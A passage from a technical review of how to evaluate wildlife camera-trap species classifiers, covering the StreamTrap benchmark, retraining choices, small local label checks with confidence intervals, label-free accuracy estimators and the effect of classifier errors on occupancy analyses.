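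2. **Give both the same tuning budget.** This means the same number of settings to try and the same rule for choosing among them, without labels from the test sites. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good settings of its own method, keeps the one with the best test score and runs the baseline once. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, luck alone would produce an average gain of about 2.4 points, more than CORAL's lead in WILDS.

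3. **Report the level and the gap.** The gap changes by the gain at familiar sites minus the gain at new ones. In the iWildCam comparison, FRR-FT gained 18.9 points over plain fine-tuning at familiar cameras and 17.0 at new ones, so the gap widened by 1.9 points although the model became much more useful. CLIP without fine-tuning had no gap at all, because it was poor everywhere. Someone choosing a model for new sites should go by the score there, and use the gap to judge how far the familiar score can mislead.

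4. **Compare the methods site by site.** The average difference needs an interval based on the number of sites, and the individual differences show whether one site produced the whole gain, as L100 did for Mixup.

5. **Repeat the comparison on other sites.** On the full MammalWeb set, v1.3 was 1.8 points more accurate than v1.2 by the like-for-like score, and the difference was significant even when Fergus resampled contributors. On the images without overlap, it was 0.1 points. The smaller set can't rule out a real gain of one or two points, so the next test should include more contributors whose pictures are absent from the training archive.

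## Testing at the site itself and over time

A gain across many new sites is an average over them. Someone who installs the model at one site needs to know how accurate it is there, and whether it will stay accurate as the vegetation, light and mix of animals change with the seasons.

### One camera, month after month

The StreamTrap benchmark, from *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, covers this situation. It draws on 17 data sets in the LILA BC repository, which include 4,889 cameras, and keeps the 546 cameras with more than 1,000 usable images spanning at least six months. It divides each camera's images into periods of about 30 days and merges any period with fewer than 200 images into a neighbouring one. A model may train on labelled images from every period so far and is then tested on images from the next period.

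The images are crops around animals that MegaDetector found with high confidence, so the test leaves out empty frames and animals that are hard to detect. The score is balanced accuracy averaged over the periods, excluding species with fewer than ten images in a period.

The makers first tested BioCLIP 2 without further training, giving it a list of the species expected at each camera. It was over 90% accurate at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% accurate at 162. The average over all 546 cameras was 84.3%, which is a poor guide to the accuracy at many of them.

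They then retrained the model on each camera's own images. The table gives averages for 20 cameras, which they chose to span the range of BioCLIP 2's scores.

| Model | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2 without further training | 75.8 |
| Plain retraining on all past periods | 53.2 |
| Improved retraining on all past periods | 82.2 |
| Improved retraining on all periods, including those tested | 90.4 |

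Plain retraining lowered the model's balanced accuracy at all 20 cameras. The share of mislabeled images may have risen by less than balanced accuracy fell, because balanced accuracy gives rare species as much weight as common ones.

### Why retraining did harm

Change over time is only part of the explanation. Plain retraining on images from all periods, including those tested, still gave worse results than the original BioCLIP 2 at 214 of the 546 cameras.

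They attribute much of the remaining difficulty to the shortage of images of rare species. At an average camera, the two most common species account for about 71% of the images, with about 4,500 images against 49 for the two rarest. A network trained on such data becomes biased towards the common species.

The mix of species also changes from one period to the next. If p_j(c) is the share of species c in period j, the makers measure the change as

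Σ |p_j(c) − p_{j+1}(c)|,

summed over species and averaged over successive periods. Half of this number is the share of images that would have to change species to turn one period's mix into the next. One of their example cameras scores 0.77, so about 39% of its images would have to change. Another scores 0.12, or about 6%.

The improved recipe combines two techniques. One is a different loss, balanced softmax:

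−log( n_y exp(η_y) / Σ n_c exp(η_c) ),

where η_c is the network's score for species c, n_c is the number of training images of that species, and y is the correct species. The counts already favour common species during training, so the network does not have to learn that preference. The classifier then leaves the counts out when it labels new images. The other technique, LoRA, keeps the network's original parameters fixed and trains only some small added matrices, which limits how much the network can forget.

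Neither the new loss nor LoRA helped much alone. In a separate test at 20 cameras, with training images from all periods, plain retraining scored 85.9%, the new loss 85.1%, LoRA 86.0%, and the new loss combined with LoRA 90.3%.

The makers write that the improved recipe "consistently outperforms" the original model, BioCLIP 2, when it trains only on past periods, but their table shows that it did worse at 5 of the 20 cameras. The gain averaged 16 points at the eight cameras where BioCLIP 2 started at about 70% or less, and was close to zero on average at the other twelve. A user should therefore measure the original model's accuracy before paying for labels to retrain it.

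A correct list of local species can improve results nearly as much as retraining. At ten cameras, the benchmark's makers replaced the local list with all 1,096 classes in the benchmark. BioCLIP 2 fell from 82.5% to 37.8%, while the retrained model fell only from 83.7% to 76.7%. Retraining on past images therefore added about 39 points without the local list and about one point with it.

### Deciding when to retrain

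Retraining a model on only a few months of local labels may make it perform worse than not retraining it at all. At eight cameras with more than a year of images, a model was retrained up to different points, then frozen and tested on later periods. It scored 76.2% with no retraining, 73.1% with retraining through the first quarter of the periods, 77.8% through half and 82.7% through three quarters. The test periods differed between figures, so easier months may explain some of the rise.

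StreamTrap also tested whether unlabelled images could show when to retrain. It used retraining decisions from 80 cameras, and retraining raised the next period's score in half of these cases. One rule retrained when the model's confidence fell, and another when new images looked different from old ones. Both rules made the right choice only 47 to 48% of the time, no better than chance.

Adjusting the retrained model afterwards looks more promising. For example, one can average its parameters with those of the original model, or return to a version from an earlier month that resembles the coming one. At 50 cameras, the best adjustment for each camera raised the average from 79.8% to 86.7%, almost the 87.0% of a model trained on all periods. But the researchers state that they chose the adjustments using labels from the test periods, which a user would not have, so 86.7% is an upper limit.

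### The case for testing across sites

The StreamTrap team object that research has concentrated on transfer between cameras, while ecologists mostly want a model that stays accurate at a fixed site. Their results support the call for tests over time, but cross-site tests remain just as necessary because every fixed site starts as a new one. BioCLIP 2's score before any retraining measures how well a general model transfers to a camera.

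Many surveys also end before retraining could help. *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images* (Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues, 2024) used data from 176 cameras in Kenya and 148 in Nepal, and each survey lasted about two months. Under StreamTrap's protocol, a two-month survey would have one period for training and one for testing. The benchmark excluded 89% of the cameras in its source data sets, partly because they had too few images or too short a record.

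An alert system has even less time for local testing. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* describes a site in Kenya where an elephant alert opens a valve on a water supply. A model there must recognise elephants before anyone has labelled a season of local pictures, so only tests at other sites can help the buyer choose a model.

Those tests can reveal large differences. The same paper compares four models on 27,678 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. DeepFaune-SSA, a regional classifier that works on MegaDetector's crops, identified the species correctly in 90.1% of the images. Two regional models that detect and classify animals in a single step were correct in 55.6% and 54.7%, mostly because they detected no animal in about a quarter of the images. SpeciesNet was correct in 53.0%. It gave a species name for only 57% of the images, but 93.6% of those names were right,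 and most of its other labels were correct but too broad, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo.

### A check with 200 labels

Once a model is running, a modest sample of local labels shows how well it works there:

1. Draw 200 image sequences at random from the whole season, including some that the model calls empty. Sampling sequences stops one long burst from filling the sample.
2. Have an expert label them without seeing the model's answers. The expert should be free to name species for which the model has no label.
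3. Calculate the accuracy and its interval.
4. Choose a confidence threshold below which a person reviews the label.
5. Repeat the check each season, and after any change of camera or model.

For an accuracy p measured on n independent images, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

At 80% accuracy, the interval is ±5.5 points with 200 images, ±11 with 50 and ±2.8 with 800. It is wider if the sequences come from a few cameras or days, in which case the evaluator can use the clustering correction described earlier.

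The expert's labels need checking too. Bevan and colleagues rechecked a random 10% of the images of each species and relabelled the whole species if more than 3% were wrong.

The same 200 sequences can help set the threshold. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Accept labels with confidence of at least | Accepted | Correct | Accuracy (95% interval) | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 160 | 80% (74–85%) | 0% |
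| 0.7 | 150 | 135 | 90% (84–94%) | 25% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 96 | 96% (90–98%) | 50% |

A project that can tolerate 10% errors might pick 0.7, but the true error rate could then be as high as 16%. A threshold of 0.9 is safer but doubles the manual work. Picking the best of many thresholds would make the result too optimistic, so the project should compare only a few and confirm its choice on the next season's sample. It should also use local images to set the threshold, since the rule that worked at Mie in the Japanese data let through many more errors at Wakayama.

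A single confidence threshold can also remove rare species from the results. Bevan and colleagues accepted only labels with at least 70% confidence. When they trained their networks on data with many wrong labels, confidence fell and some of the rarer species disappeared from the analysis.

Two hundred random sequences give little information about a rare species. Suppose a model labels 300 of a season's 10,000 sequences "badger". An expert checks 60 of them and finds 45 correct, which gives a useful estimate of precision (75%) and suggests that about 225 of the 300 are badgers. Estimating how many badgers the model missed is harder. If the expert checks 200 of the other 9,700 sequences and finds one badger, the best estimate is about 49 missed badgers and a recall of 82%. But one in 200 is compatible with anything from one missed badger to about 270, so the recall could be anywhere from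 46% to nearly 100%.

Comparing accuracy between two seasons also takes more labels than measuring it in one. With 200 sequences per season and an accuracy near 80%, the interval for the difference is about ±8 points, so a drop from 80% to 75% could easily be chance. Measuring the difference to within 4 points would take about 770 sequences per season.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labelling new images every season takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy on new images from the model's outputs alone. One simple method, average thresholded confidence, starts with labelled images from familiar sites. If the model is 90% accurate there, the method finds the confidence level that the model exceeds on 90% of those images. If the model exceeds that level on only 70% of the images from a new site, the method predicts 70% accuracy. Another method compares the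 answers of several models and treats agreement as a sign of accuracy.

Such methods fail when a model is confidently wrong, or when several models make the same mistake. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 29 data sets with 1,444 trained models. For each data set, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' predicted scores and their true accuracies, and they called a method effective if this correlation exceeded 0.7.

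| New data | Best method | Average of ten | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial damage | 0.99 | 0.75 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 5 |
| RxRx1, new laboratory batches | 0.98 | 0.31 | 6 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.80 | 0.19 | 2 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| TerraIncognita, new cameras | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0 |

The methods did best on artificially damaged images, which earlier papers had mostly used to test them. None was effective on either camera-trap data set. One method, MDE, has strongly negative correlations where most of the others have strongly positive ones, so its scale probably runs the other way, which makes the averages somewhat too low. Reversing the scale would not make MDE effective on the camera traps.

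These correlations are also not enough for a user with one model. They measure whether a method can rank different models on the same images, and a method could do that perfectly while overestimating every model's accuracy by 20 points. StreamTrap compared one model's results across many cameras, which is closer to this user's problem. BioCLIP 2's average confidence at a camera was moderately correlated with its accuracy there, but many cameras did not fit the pattern.

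A sudden fall in confidence is still a reason to label some images. Steady confidence is not a good reason to skip the check.

### The claim that only local tests are reliable

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026), in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, go further and reject benchmark scores as evidence that a model will work elsewhere. They argue that the scores carry over only if the test images vary in the same ways as the images the model will meet in use. In open-ended tasks like wildlife monitoring, no test set can cover the many combinations of distance, angle, background and species. In a statement from the University of Exeter, O'Shea-Wheller says testing a model in the specific use case is "the only reliable way" to evaluate it.

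They are largely right about a single site. Suppose a model's accuracy averages 80% across sites, with a standard deviation between sites of 15 points, roughly the value from Schneider and colleagues' results. The average then typically misses a new site's accuracy by 15 points. Accuracy measured on n independent images from that site has a standard error of √(0.16/n), which is about 15 points when n is 7. By this measure, seven labeled images from the site are as informative as a perfectly known cross-site average. If the standard deviation between sites were only 5 points, it would take 64 images to match the average.

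Beery et al. support their broader claim with selective evidence. They cite a camera-trap classifier's 36% accuracy on one outside data set but omit its 91% accuracy in Canada. *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms* reports that even on the worse set, the correct species was among the classifier's five best guesses 65% of the time. A companion model that separates empty images from those containing animals was 91 to 94% accurate on data from three countries.

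O'Shea-Wheller and Murray also write that standard metrics can be "entirely decoupled" from true error rates. This is nearly true of some comparisons, such as the ranking of satellite encoders by calibration under cloud. But Miller and colleagues found that scores at familiar cameras accounted for 88% of the variation in pretrained networks' scores at new ones. A benchmark with held-out sites can rule out weak models and show how much accuracy varies between places, though it can't establish a model's accuracy at the next camera.

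The argument also applies to local tests. Two hundred images from May do not contain the snow, winter coats or migrating species of December, and StreamTrap shows that a camera's images can change a lot within months. A local result therefore needs a date and an expiry date, just as a cross-site result needs a list of sites.

The two researchers propose that authors publish their test images and state the conditions under which they expect a score to hold, so that users can compare those conditions with their own. They also propose linking to preview tools, web pages where users can run a model on their own pictures. These tools would make a local check easier, provided that users upload a random sample rather than a handful of clear photographs.

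### When wrong labels still support the right conclusion

Whether a local accuracy of 80% is good enough depends on the purpose. Ecologists often want to know where a species lives and what affects its distribution, and these analyses can tolerate some errors.

Daniel Thornton of Washington State University and colleagues, some of them at Google, tested this with SpeciesNet. According to Ferguson's *AI cuts wildlife tracking time from months to days* (2026), they ran images from Washington, Montana's Glacier National Park and Guatemala's Maya Biosphere Reserve through it without human review, then fitted the same occupancy models to its labels and to experts' labels. The two sets of models agreed in roughly 85 to 90% of cases on findings such as where animals occur and which environmental factors influence them. Processing took days, while expert review usually takes six or seven months.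 The Applied Ecologist's *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (2026) describes the two sets of models as remarkably similar for most mammals.

Occupancy models tolerate missed animals because they use repeated observations. Suppose the analysis records whether a species appeared at a camera each week. If deer pass four times in a week and the classifier has a 30% chance of missing each pass, it misses the deer for the whole week only 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴).

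False alarms accumulate rather than cancel out. If the classifier mistakes another animal for a lynx in 0.5% of sequences, a camera that records 200 sequences a week has a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of producing at least one false lynx record in a given week. Standard occupancy models allow for missed animals but assume that every recorded animal was present. This sensitivity to false alarms may explain why SpeciesNet did well here despite its low score in Africa, where it often gave no species name but was usually right when it gave one.

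Agreement of 85 to 90% is less impressive if many of the relationships are weak. In Bevan and colleagues' Kenyan data, the expert labels showed little evidence that distance from human infrastructure affected 13 of the 20 species. An analysis that found no effect for any species would therefore have matched the expert labels' result for 65% of them. The study also covered only some of the species the cameras record, and very rare or easily confused ones remained a problem.

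Bevan and colleagues tested how much error such analyses can tolerate. They trained networks with up to half of the training labels wrong, or with as little as 1% of the training images, and compared the results with those from expert labels. The estimated number of species per camera stayed close to the experts' count with up to 10% wrong labels or with only half the training images. Estimates of the times of day at which species were active were about as robust.

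Results for individual species were less reliable. The networks consistently reproduced the finding that zebras and elephants were more common further from human infrastructure. But they probably confused Grant's gazelle with the much more common Thomson's gazelle, and their labels often showed an effect on Grant's gazelle that the expert labels did not support. In Nepal, no version reproduced the experts' finding that nilgai, an antelope with only 185 training images, were more common outside the national park.

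A conclusion can even be right by accident. The expert labels showed that sambar deer were more common inside the Nepalese park. The standard network's labels did not show this pattern, but those from some of the networks with worse training data did. Those networks were mislabelling a growing range of other species as sambar, and these errors had probably produced the pattern.

These tests used later images from the same cameras, so errors at new sites could be more damaging. The Gabon study described earlier, *Robust ecological analysis of camera trap data*, did use new stations. It found that automated labels can match expert labels for estimating species richness, activity and occupancy, except for chimpanzee occupancy. However, Santoro, Gutiérrez‐Zapata and colleagues (2025) found in *Essential tools but overlooked bias* that low precision and poor recall can substantially bias occupancy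 models, especially for rare or nocturnal species.

For a weekly occupancy analysis, an expert can remove most of the damaging errors without reviewing every image. For each rare species, camera and week, the expert checks the sequences labelled as that species and stops at the first correct one. A single confirmed lynx, for example, is enough to record the species as present that week. If none of the labels is correct, the expert deletes the record.
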